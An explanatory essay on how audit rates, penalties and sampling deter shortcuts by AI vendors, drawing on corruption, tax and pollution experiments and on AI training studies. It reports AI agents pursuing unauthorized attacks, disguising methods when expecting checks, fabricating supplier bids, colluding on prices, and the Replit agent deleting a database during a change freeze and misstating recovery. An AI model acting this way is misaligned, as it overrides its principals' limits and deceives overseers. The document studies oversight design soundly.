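An agent facing an impossible task needs a reason to give up. Gans and Holden show that if stopping earns nothing and detection only forfeits the reward, an unauthorized attempt with no other downside for the agent is never worse than stopping, and is better unless detection is certain. One agent quoted in the Mint article acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

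If an unauthorized attempt has a 90% chance of detection, it earns a tenth of the reward on average, so partial credit of more than a tenth makes stopping the better choice. At a 50% chance of detection, the credit has to exceed half the reward. But then an agent with a 40% chance of solving the task honestly would also do better to stop. A larger penalty for unauthorized attempts allows a smaller credit, which avoids this problem.

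An invoice client faces the same choice with illegible documents. Suppose the vendor earns $2 for a guess that is wrong half the time, and nothing for returning the invoice as unreadable. If the client checks 3% of the batch and an exposed error costs the vendor only the $2 fee, the vendor earns about $1.97 per guess on average. With the $444 charge, it loses about $4 per guess on average, so it would rather return the invoice.

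The company may also want an agent that has already broken a rule to stop and report it. Reducing the penalty for agents that report themselves encourages disclosure, but it can also make the original violation more attractive. Gans and Holden find that a separate penalty for continuing can resolve this conflict if the penalty can be raised high enough and the agent would find it hard enough to continue without leaving evidence.

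A vendor could also abuse credit for stopping by returning difficult invoices that it was able to read. The client can check for this by including returned invoices in the random draw and having the bookkeeper try to read them.

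## Do rare audits change behaviour in practice?

In theory, a vendor switches from shortcuts to careful work once the audit rate passes g/(rL). No field experiment has tested that threshold directly, and the best-known audit experiments raise the chance of an audit far above the few percent a client would like to pay for. They do show that people and firms behave better when they expect more checks, but the improvement is often partial.

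### Road projects in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant. The government's audit agency normally checks about 4% of these projects. After the villages had their grants but before construction began, a random group of villages learned that the agency would definitely audit their project.

Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. He compared the estimated cost with the amount the village claimed to have spent. Missing spending fell from 27.7% with the usual 4% audit rate to 19.2% where an audit was certain, a drop of 8.5 percentage points. One of his statistical models gives a drop of only 4.8 points, but all his models give about 9 when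 he includes smaller structures such as culverts. The two percentages are less certain than the difference between them, because some sand and gravel always disappears during construction, and Olken had to estimate how much by building four short test roads.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop, since the engineers finished measuring before the final audits took place. The agency had already audited one village in each area to show that it was serious, but Olken found no significant difference in the effect between those villages and the others.

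Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, which suggests that the detection rate and the penalty were low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and didn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the main threat was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% was missing in those villages. This fits the theory that audits and penalties reinforce each other, although he didn't assign the elections at random.

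Some officials may also have switched to a form of corruption that the auditors didn't look for. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on an audited project than on an unaudited one. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of favoritism, though officials under scrutiny may have hired people they trusted. Likewise, if a bookkeeper checks an invoice vendor's account codes more often but doesn't check due dates, the vendor could take less care over the due dates.

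The experiment doesn't show what a 4% audit rate achieves compared with no audits at all. It also provides little evidence about the effect of small increases in the rate. If theft fell in proportion to the increase, raising the rate from 4% to 14% would reduce missing spending by less than one percentage point. The theory predicts a less even response, with each official becoming honest at a different audit rate.

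### Tax returns in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people from both halves. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said half of the group would be audited.

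Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening a tax audit led people to report more income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. Their experiment isolates the effect of the threat better than the Indonesian one does, because the taxpayers differed only in what they had read. But even the weaker letter stated a 50% chance of an audit, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a 3% chance.

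People the tax authority had audited also reported more income the following year. Kleven and colleagues conclude that being audited raised people's estimate of their chance of being caught. That is another reason for a client to tell the vendor about every check, including those that found nothing.

The type of income mattered much more than the letters. In the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate is 0.3% for income that an employer, bank or other third party also reports to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Although third parties report 95% of all income, most evasion comes from the remaining 5%. A client gets a similar benefit wherever it can automatically check the vendor's results against someone else's records, such as by matching invoice totals to bank payments.

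### Polluting factories and call centers

In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when auditors report more honestly. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent independent staff to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

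These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the repeat measurements or of the threat of an audit, but it does show that factories responded when the detection rate rose. A client who lets the vendor choose and pay the checker should expect more false passes and worse work.

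In a second experiment, which the same four researchers published in 2018, the regulator inspected a randomly chosen group of factories more than twice as often as the others. The inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Frequent checks seem to have little deterrent effect when the penalty for failing one is small.

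Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor (2002) studied employees who asked for donations by telephone. The employees earned more for recording more pledges, so they could gain by making some up. The company called back some of the supposed donors to check. For the experiment, it varied how closely employees appeared to be monitored and kept measuring how many false pledges they recorded. Pay and the work stayed the same, so this isolates the effect of the perceived audit rate.

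Many employees recorded more false pledges when monitoring seemed lax. But a substantial number didn't respond to the change, and the difference was related to how well employees felt the company treated them. A client with one vendor can't tell in advance whether that vendor would cheat more under lax monitoring. The threshold g/(rL) is useful because it protects the client even against a vendor who cheats whenever it expects to gain from it.

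### Laboratory inspection games

The paradox of penalties is the prediction that a higher penalty reduces inspections but not violations. Heiko Rauhut tested this in the laboratory in 2009 and ran further experiments in 2015. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* reviews this work and reports that inspectors do inspect less when the penalty is higher, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

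If vendors behave like people in laboratory experiments, a higher penalty would reduce both shortcuts and checks. The drop in shortcuts may not last, though. Tsebelis expected violations to return once enforcement eased, and a laboratory session may be too short to show that.

In another experiment, Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues compared penalties with rewards. Some employers fined workers whom an inspection caught shirking, while others paid a bonus to workers whom an inspection found working. Fines reduced shirking more than bonuses did. Theory predicts this because employers pay the bonus only if they inspect, which gives them a reason to inspect less.

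### What can respond to a penalty when the vendor uses AI?

All of these experiments tested people and the organizations they run. An AI vendor is also an organization, and its managers have money to lose. They decide which model to use and whether to pay for a second pass, so they can respond to a penalty much as a factory owner does. In the invoice example, the shortcut is the managers' choice of a cheaper model. A penalty of $444 per defect can discourage that choice without affecting the model.

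During training, a penalty can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't know the penalty exists. Developers score the model's answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If an audit exposes an error and lowers the score, the model becomes less likely to make similar errors.

This form of deterrence needs many audits. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers during training, 6% are wrong, and the developer checks 3% of the answers and catches 90% of the errors among them. On average, the developer penalizes fewer than two of the 60 wrong answers. A larger penalty makes up for the low audit rate on average, but the model then learns from a few large, erratic corrections.

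A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so a penalty that the client later charges the vendor doesn't change the model unless someone retrains or replaces it. The model may behave differently if its instructions mention the penalty, but it doesn't lose any money. A warning also can't make a cheap model do work that it isn't capable of.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan, describes an experiment on models in training that uses two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model. One copy, the solver, receives a programming problem and either writes a solution or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, reads the solution and either writes a single test meant to expose a bug or lets the solution pass. The researchers then run the solution against the correct tests to see which copy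 was right.

Each model's reward depends on what both models did. The researchers gave each possible outcome a value: 1 for a correct solution that passes, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm, and −1 for an error that the auditor misses. A separate program chooses among eight sets of rewards for the two models. In each of 80 rounds, it trains the models with one set, measures the average value of the outcomes on other problems, and uses the result to choose the next set.

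The paper calls any wrong solution a hallucination and counts these as a share of all responses, including those where the solver declined.

| Training | Wrong solutions, problems similar to the training set | Wrong solutions, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 85% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 61% | 84% |
| Adaptive rewards | 29% | 57% |

The claimed 52% reduction in the rate of wrong solutions compares the adaptive method on the first set of problems with the best alternative, which used a different fixed set of rewards and got about 60% of its solutions wrong. The claimed 32% reduction is for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. On its 400 tasks, the solver with adaptive rewards gave 227 wrong solutions, and the solver with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 gave 336.

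Part of the improvement came from declining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver solved fewer problems than the one with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and scored by the researchers' own values, its results were worse than the untrained model's. But the problems it declined there were mostly ones it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer them, 99% of its solutions were wrong. By contrast, a solver trained alone with a small reward for declining learned to decline all 400 tasks.

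A client can benefit when the vendor declines an item, even if fewer items get completed. If the vendor returns an invoice uncoded, the bookkeeper codes it for $15. An undetected defect costs $50, so the client benefits whenever the vendor's coding would have had more than a 30% chance of being wrong.

The experiment also produced an auditor that stopped checking. Partway through training under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor let 99.7% of solutions pass. According to the paper, these rewards gave it too little reason to keep looking for bugs as correct solutions became more common.

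It's less clear that changing the rewards over time caused the improvement. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. At the end of training, the program's estimates for all eight sets of rewards were almost the same, between 0.26 and 0.28, and the set that had worked badly when fixed was third best.

The auditor sees every solution the solver submits, so the experiment doesn't test rare audits. The paper proposes a version that would. A more expensive judge, such as a person, would review every solution the auditor flags and a small random share of those it passes. If the judge found an error in a solution the auditor had passed, both the solver and the auditor could receive a penalty, so the auditor couldn't avoid blame by staying silent. If the judge reviewed 2% of the passed solutions, each of those reviews would count 50 times in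 the estimate of overall quality. The estimate would be right on average but imprecise, because each of those reviews would carry so much weight. The paper doesn't report a test of this design.

### AI sellers that buyers can't judge

Other experiments look at deployed models that only read their instructions. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 played both the sellers and the buyers of an expert service. Each buyer has a large or a small problem but can't tell which. Solving a large problem costs the seller 6 units, while a cheap treatment that leaves it unsolved costs 2. The seller can save 4 units by cheating, but the buyer then loses a benefit worth 10.

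Sellers given no objective or told to pursue their own interest tried to cheat whenever the rules allowed it. Telling sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain removed almost all of the dishonesty. But in 16-round markets, sellers told to care about fairness often gave buyers with small problems the expensive treatment.

The market's rules had less consistent effects. When sellers had to solve every buyer's problem, all buyers took part. Erlei and Meub call this rule liability, but it doesn't test whether an occasional penalty would work, because sellers couldn't give the cheap treatment for a large problem at all.

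Under another rule, buyers could verify which treatment they had received. Theory predicts that sellers will then charge 3 units for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. A seller with these prices earns 1 unit on either treatment and has no reason to give the wrong one, so buyers can trust that seller. In the simulation, this rule worked no better than having no rule. Buyers looked for low prices and mostly ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller.

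The threat of losing future business was also weak. When buyers could recognize a seller who had cheated them in an earlier round, cheating often fell, but the effect was small and inconsistent. Repeat business can keep a vendor honest only if the client is willing to leave, but these buyers mostly chose the lowest price. The threat was also weaker because the final round was known in advance, and a seller has no reputation to protect at the end.

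### Vending machines run for profit

The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a simulation by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School. Twenty AI models each ran a vending machine business for a simulated year. They were instructed to maximize profit, but were neither told to break rules nor forbidden to. Models invented company policies to avoid processing returns, refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal, and agreed on prices with competitors.

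One result closely resembles a vendor's shortcut. The simulation charged the agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning. Agents that had at first considered refund requests carefully began to dismiss most of them to save money, often without reading them properly. Nobody had suggested this, which shows that an AI agent can find a saving like g by itself.

The problem persists in newer models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers in a similar simulation, which it finished with a record average balance of $11,182.

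These simulations show that deployed models respond to a profit goal, but neither report describes an audit or a penalty. Erlei and Meub didn't vary the chance of an audit. So none of the three can show whether telling an agent "we check 3% of your work" would improve its behaviour, or whether 30% would work better than 3%. The Hugging Face incident suggests that expecting a check can affect how deployed agents behave, but there it led them to disguise their methods.

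A client or vendor could test whether audit notices affect its own work by giving the same model several sets of invoices with known correct codes and changing only the audit rate stated in the instructions. If a notice reduced defects from 6% to 1%, about 280 invoices with the notice and 280 without would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting a reduction from 6% to 5% would take about 11,000 of each.

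## What do spot-checks miss when errors are rare but severe?

Most of the defects considered so far cost the client $50 each and occur by the dozen. Suppose a carefully coded batch also contains one severe error, a wrong invoice code that releases a $500,000 payment the client should have disputed.

### One severe error among 10,000 invoices

A random sample of 300 invoices from the batch of 10,000 has a 3% chance of including the one with the severe error. The bookkeeper notices nine errors in ten, so the chance of finding it is 2.7%. If the bookkeeper never missed an error, a 95% chance of finding this one would require checking 9,500 invoices, at a cost of $142,500. With this bookkeeper, even checking the whole batch would give only a 90% chance.

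If the client knew that the batch contained the error, each random check would save an average of $45 (0.9 × $500,000 / 10,000), three times its price. But a client who bought 300 checks would still bear the full loss more than 97% of the time.

A clean sample proves little about severe errors. After 300 clean checks, the rule of three still allows up to about 100 defects in the batch, even if the checks missed nothing. Those defects would cost $5,000 if all were ordinary and $50 million if all were severe. The client knows enough about its own invoices to consider 100 severe errors unlikely, but the sample alone doesn't rule them out.

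The client would need about 3 million clean checks to show that severe errors occur in fewer than one invoice in a million, by the same formula for the chance of a miss. That means checking every invoice in 300 batches, which would cost $45 million.

### The same limit in software and driverless cars

Engineers who build safety-critical systems have long faced this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Accumulating that many hours in testing would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

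Repairing each bug and extrapolating from the falling failure rate doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified.

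Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. So the limit depends on how long each check takes. A client can run a million automatic comparisons of invoice totals, but can't pay a bookkeeper to do a million re-checks.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.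 In the same way, a client can measure the rate of $50 defects with a few hundred checks but cannot realistically measure the rate of much rarer $500,000 ones.

In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher objects that nobody puts a car on the road without other evidence that it is safe. The researcher's group asks instead how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. This question is more realistic, but a small sample still adds very little. Suppose the client believes there is a 10% chance that the vendor's process makes a severe error on one invoice in 10,000, and a 90% chance that it never makes one. After 300 clean checks, the 10% falls only to 9.7%, so most of the client's confidence has to come from what it knows about the process.

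### Why average losses mislead

A client could estimate the money lost to defects, instead of counting them, by adding up the losses in the sample and scaling the total up to the batch. In a careful batch with one severe error, the true loss is $505,000. About 97% of samples of 300 miss the severe error. A typical one of these contains three ordinary defects, so the client would estimate a loss of $5,000, with a margin of error of $5,600. The other 3% include the severe error, and if the bookkeeper notices it, the estimate is nearly $17 million. With a perfect check, these estimates are right on average, but none of them is close to the true loss. When a sample misses the severe error, the margin of error doesn't account for it either, because the client calculates it from that same sample.

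Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a defect costs more than x dollars is

(m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. At α = 3, the most expensive 1% of defects account for about 5% of all losses. At α = 1.2, they account for 46%. A sample of 300 invoices from a careful batch contains about three defects, and there is a 97% chance that none of them belongs to that top 1%.

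Larger samples also help less than usual. With ordinary data, a client needs four times as many observations to halve the typical error of an average. At α = 1.2 the client needs about 64 times as many, and at α = 1 or below the distribution has no finite average to estimate.

Recent evidence suggests that damage from AI editing is concentrated in rare, severe errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 kinds of professional work. Each task paired an instruction to transform a document with one to undo the change. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers measured damage by comparing the result with the original, using a separate program for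 each kind of document.

After ten such pairs of edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. In every model, at least four fifths of the total damage came from critical failures, which Laban and colleagues defined as single pairs of edits that lowered the similarity score by at least 10 points. Many other edits were almost perfect.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Share of damage from critical failures |
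|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 81% |

The better models mostly avoided or postponed critical failures, but they weren't much better at avoiding small errors. A short trial is therefore a poor guide to a long job. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%.

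Weaker models mainly deleted content, which a client could notice by counting the entries. The strongest models mostly kept the right number of entries but changed their contents. An AI judge may not detect how serious such changes are. When Laban and colleagues replaced their own programs with GPT 5.4 and other general-purpose measures of similarity, the new scores matched the programs' scores only moderately, and no measure explained more than a quarter of the variation in them.

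The failure rates probably don't carry over to invoices. The researchers chose tasks that require restructuring a whole document, and they mostly had models rewrite the files without tools. Giving four models basic tools made them slightly worse, but the researchers acknowledge that their tool setup was not state-of-the-art. Models also improve quickly. OpenAI's GPT 4o scored 14.7% on the full test, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. The uneven pattern of damage seems more likely to last, since it appeared in all 19 models.

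### Common faults and rare triggers

An AI model tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, whereas people make scattered mistakes. This repetition can make a spot-check very effective. Suppose the vendor's model misreads one common invoice layout, which spoils 6% of the batch. The chance that 300 checks include none of the 600 affected invoices is about one in 100 million. Together, the errors would distort the client's tax return and cost $500,000, but the client will almost certainly find out in time.

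Now suppose that the fault appears only when a supplier issues a credit note in a foreign currency, and that five invoices in the batch meet this condition. A random sample of 300 has about a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 4,500 checks and cost the client $67,500. Although the fault occurs every time the condition is met, the sample can reveal it only by including one of those five invoices.

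Finding one error is more valuable when the same error repeats. A client who finds one of the five and works out its cause can search the whole batch for foreign credit notes and correct all five. With that search, 300 perfect checks would correct an average of 0.7 of the five errors, compared with 0.15 without it. A client who finds a defect should therefore look for its cause before drawing any more invoices.

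Some severe errors show up only when items are compared with each other. If the vendor returns the same $250,000 invoice twice under different reference numbers, each copy can have the correct code, and the client will still pay twice. A random sample of 300 of the 10,000 invoices has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of including both copies. A computer can compare all the invoices with each other in seconds, so a complete automatic check is cheaper and better than a random one for this kind of error.

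Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that an AI agent can carry out dozens of operations that a person would approve individually but that together produce an outcome nobody wanted. A reviewer who samples single operations may find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Why penalties and later checks fall short

A penalty for severe errors works only if the vendor can do something to make them less likely. If careful work and shortcuts carry the same risk of a severe error, the penalty gives the vendor no reason to work carefully. The vendor can only add the expected penalty to its price or turn down the job. A penalty helps prevent accidents to the extent that the vendor knows of a precaution, such as checking the largest invoices a second time, and can afford to take it.

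The size of the loss is another obstacle. If the client's 300 checks were the only way to discover the error, the vendor would have to lose about $18.5 million when caught for its average loss to equal the client's $500,000. But the vendor makes only $10,000 on a careful batch. If it can lose no more than its $20,000 fee, because of a liability cap or a lack of other assets, a severe error costs it an average of $540. It would therefore not spend $600 on a precaution that is certain to save the client $500,000.

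People often discover severe errors without a spot-check because they eventually notice that money is missing. The vendor then loses its whole $20,000, but that is only 4% of the client's loss.

An insurer could cover the difference. Catalini and colleagues expect a firm's value to depend increasingly on its ability to absorb such risks and insure the results of autonomous work. If one batch in ten contains a severe error, a fair premium is $50,000 per batch, two and a half times the vendor's fee. If only one in 1,000 does, the premium is $500. A single client can't tell these cases apart with spot-checks, but an insurer with thousands of clients can learn the error rate from their claims.

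A spot-check can also find a severe error too late. After finding an ordinary defect, the client can withhold a fee and usually correct the code. But if the wrong code has already released the $500,000, finding it a week later may not bring the money back.

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had declared a freeze on all changes and told it not to proceed without his approval. This account rests largely on Lemkin's own social media posts.

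The deletion came on the ninth day. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had already complained of unauthorized changes and invented data, but still seemed positive about the product at the end of day eight. Even if all eight days had been flawless and each counted as one random check, they would have ruled out only a failure rate above 31% per day, with 95% confidence. They also weren't a random sample of the agent's future work, which changed as the project went on.

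Reviewing the agent's actions on the evening of day nine would have come too late to prevent the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of customers' development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. These changes limit what a mistake can destroy, and none of them involves checking more of the agent's work.

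Stopping an agent in time can be hard even for someone who is watching. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she shut down the program.

### Checking every item that could be severe

If the client can tell which invoices could cause a severe error, it can re-check all of those instead of sampling at random. Suppose only the 400 invoices above $10,000 could cause one. Re-checking them all costs $6,000 and has a 90% chance of finding the severe error, compared with 3.6% for re-checking 400 random invoices at the same cost.

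The full check of large invoices pays for itself if a severe error occurs in at least one batch in 75, because $6,000 / (0.9 × $500,000) is 1.3%. Having a second bookkeeper check the same 400 invoices would cut the chance of a miss from 10% to 1% if the two make mistakes independently, but this is worth another $6,000 only if severe errors occur in at least one batch in seven or eight. The client could also have its own bookkeeper code these invoices instead of the vendor for the same $6,000, though a bookkeeper can cause a severe error too.

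The remaining 9,600 invoices form a separate group, or stratum, from which the client checks a random sample to bound the number of ordinary defects. The client can divide this group further, for example by checking 150 of the 1,000 invoices from new suppliers and 150 of the 8,600 routine ones. If the check catches every defect and finds none in either sample, the client can be 95% confident that the new suppliers' invoices contain at most about 18 defects, and separately 95% confident that the routine ones contain at most about 170. The chance that at least one of these bounds is wrong can be as high as 10%.

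In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of checks among strata to estimate a total as precisely as possible. The client should check each stratum in proportion to its number of items multiplied by the standard deviation of their losses. Suppose the 400 large invoices contain one severe error in every ten batches. The standard deviation of their losses is then about $7,900 per invoice, versus $5 for the small invoices. Neyman's formula would assign the large invoices 66 times as many checks as all the small ones together, so in practice the client would check every large invoice first.

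Checking riskier items more often depends on a good guess about where severe errors can occur. If the client sorts invoices only by amount, it will check a $200 invoice no more often than any other small one. But that invoice may come from a supplier under sanctions, and paying it could bring a $500,000 fine.

### Sampling in proportion to value

When risk doesn't divide neatly into groups, the client can instead give every invoice a chance of selection in proportion to its amount. Auditors have long used this method, which they call monetary unit sampling. Suppose the batch is worth $20 million, $16 million of it in the 400 large invoices. The client lines up all the invoices, picks a random starting dollar, and counts from there, selecting the invoice that contains each 66,667th dollar. This makes 300 selections, although the largest invoices can be selected more than once.

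| Amount of the invoice | Chance of selection, simple random sample of 300 | Chance of selection in proportion to value |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 3% | 0.3% |
| $5,000 | 3% | 7.5% |
| $40,000 | 3% | 60% |
| $500,000 | 3% | 100% |

If 300 such selections contain no errors and the check is perfect, miscoded invoices make up at most about 1% of the batch's value, or $200,000. A simple random sample of 300 with no errors would still allow about 100 miscoded invoices, which would be worth at least $4 million if they were the 100 largest.

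Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, combine this idea with the confidence sequences used in risk-limiting election audits. Their financial version estimates the misstated share of a company's reported money,

m* = Σ π(i) f(i),

where π(i) is the share of the total value in transaction i and f(i) is the part of that transaction's value that is wrong. The auditor continues until the interval for m* is narrower than a chosen width ε. The risk that the interval doesn't contain the true share stays below a chosen limit δ.

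Since some transactions are more likely to be drawn than others, the auditor weights each result by π(i)/q(i), where π(i) is the transaction's share of the total value and q(i) is its chance of being drawn. In the example, a $500,000 invoice makes up 2.5% of the total value but has only a 0.01% chance of being drawn first in a simple random sample. An error in it would therefore count 250 times, and the auditor could not rule out a large error until very late in the sampling. If the auditor instead draws invoices in proportion to their value, every weight is 1, which removes much of the heavy tail from the estimate.

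The best way to be completely certain is to check transactions from the largest down until the rest are worth less than ε. At ε = 5%, the client must check the 400 large invoices and, if the small ones are all about the same size, about 7,200 of those too. If it accepts a 5% risk, about 59 error-free draws are enough, with each transaction's chance of being drawn proportional to its value. It needs a few more if it wants to be free to stop at any time.

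Shekhar and colleagues also let an AI system score each transaction for how wrong it is likely to be. The auditor can draw transactions with probability proportional to value multiplied by score, or use the scores after the draw to make the estimate more precise. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, and the second method phases out scores that turn out not to predict the errors. Poor scores can still waste effort if they guide the draw. If the AI system gives a badly wrong invoice a very low score, the auditor will seldom draw it, and must allow for the very large weight it would carry if drawn.

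Value-weighted sampling assumes that the client can lose at most the recorded amount. But the sanctioned supplier's $200 invoice can cost the client more than $200, and value-weighting makes it a tenth as likely to be drawn as simple random sampling would. The assumption also fails when the vendor understates an amount. If the vendor records a $500,000 invoice as $500, the client will probably not select it. The client can prevent this by taking the amounts from its own records.

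### Deming's all-or-none rule

If a client wants only to minimize its average cost from defects, sampling may be the wrong choice altogether. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out a rule that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming described in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of repairing the final product if a defective part gets through, and p the average share of defective parts. Inspecting a part costs k₁, and letting it through costs an average of p × k₂. The cheaper choice is therefore to inspect if

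p > k₁/k₂

and otherwise not to. The same comparison applies to every part in the batch, so the client should inspect all of them or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a defective circuit later cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, and the tests wasted almost $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking was worthwhile if more than 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

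A check costs the invoice client $15 and catches 90% of errors, so the break-even error rate is 33% for ordinary defects that cost $50 and 3.3 in 100,000 for severe errors that cost $500,000. Ordinary defects are well below their break-even rate in both careful work (1%) and shortcut work (6%). But a single severe error in a batch of 10,000 invoices is a rate of 10 in 100,000, which justifies checking every invoice. If the severe error can occur only in the 400 large invoices, the client should apply the rule to each group separately, checking all the large invoices and none of the small ones.

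A client may still have good reasons to sample the small ones. Deming's rule requires a known and stable defect rate, and SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is under control. In 1985, the engineer Emmanuel Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice followed the rule. He stressed that the rule depends on no batches from an out-of-control process reaching inspection. An AI vendor can easily break that condition by changing its model overnight.

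The rule also treats p as fixed, but a vendor that expects no checks will take the shortcut. If the penalty is large enough, 300 checks costing $4,500 in total prevent $25,000 in additional defects, even though the rule would not justify any of the checks.

The rule minimizes average cost, but a client that can't survive a $500,000 loss cares about more than the average. Such a client may reasonably check everything even when the error rate is somewhat below 3 in 100,000, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

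### When nobody can tell which items are severe

All the targeted remedies fail if the severe error could come from any of the 10,000 invoices. Under Deming's rule, the client should check everything, for $150,000, if severe errors are more common than 3 in 100,000, and check nothing if they are less common. To show that they are less common, the client would need about 100,000 clean checks, which would cost $1.5 million. So the client can't use sampling to decide whether it needs a full check, and has to rely on experience with similar work.

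Checking every invoice may be worthwhile if the check is cheaper. Suppose an AI checker costs 5 cents per invoice and flags 90% of invoices with errors and 5% of correct ones. It checks a careful batch for $500 and flags about 585 invoices, which the bookkeeper re-checks for about $8,800. If the checker and the bookkeeper are both as good at finding severe errors as ordinary ones, together they catch 81% of severe errors. This pays off if a severe error occurs in at least one batch in 44.

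The AI checker's detection rate for severe errors is uncertain, and it may be much lower than 0.9 if the checker has the same weaknesses as the vendor's model. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence for this reason. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several separately written programs and comparing their answers. If two programs each fail on one in 100,000 inputs, independently of each other, both fail on the same input only once in 10 billion. But nobody can confirm that independence by testing, because it would take about as many tests as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

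The client can also limit the cost of an error. If it requires a person to approve any payment above $5,000, a wrong code can't cost more than that. The break-even rate then rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000, which about 1,000 clean checks can rule out for $15,000. Backups and a separate test database have a similar effect for software. These limits work even against errors no one has thought of, as long as the vendor's AI can't get around them. But they slow the work down, and some harm, such as the release of confidential records, has no upper limit in money. If the client can neither recognize the items that could cause such harm nor limit the damage, a spot-check gives it no good reason to delegate the work.
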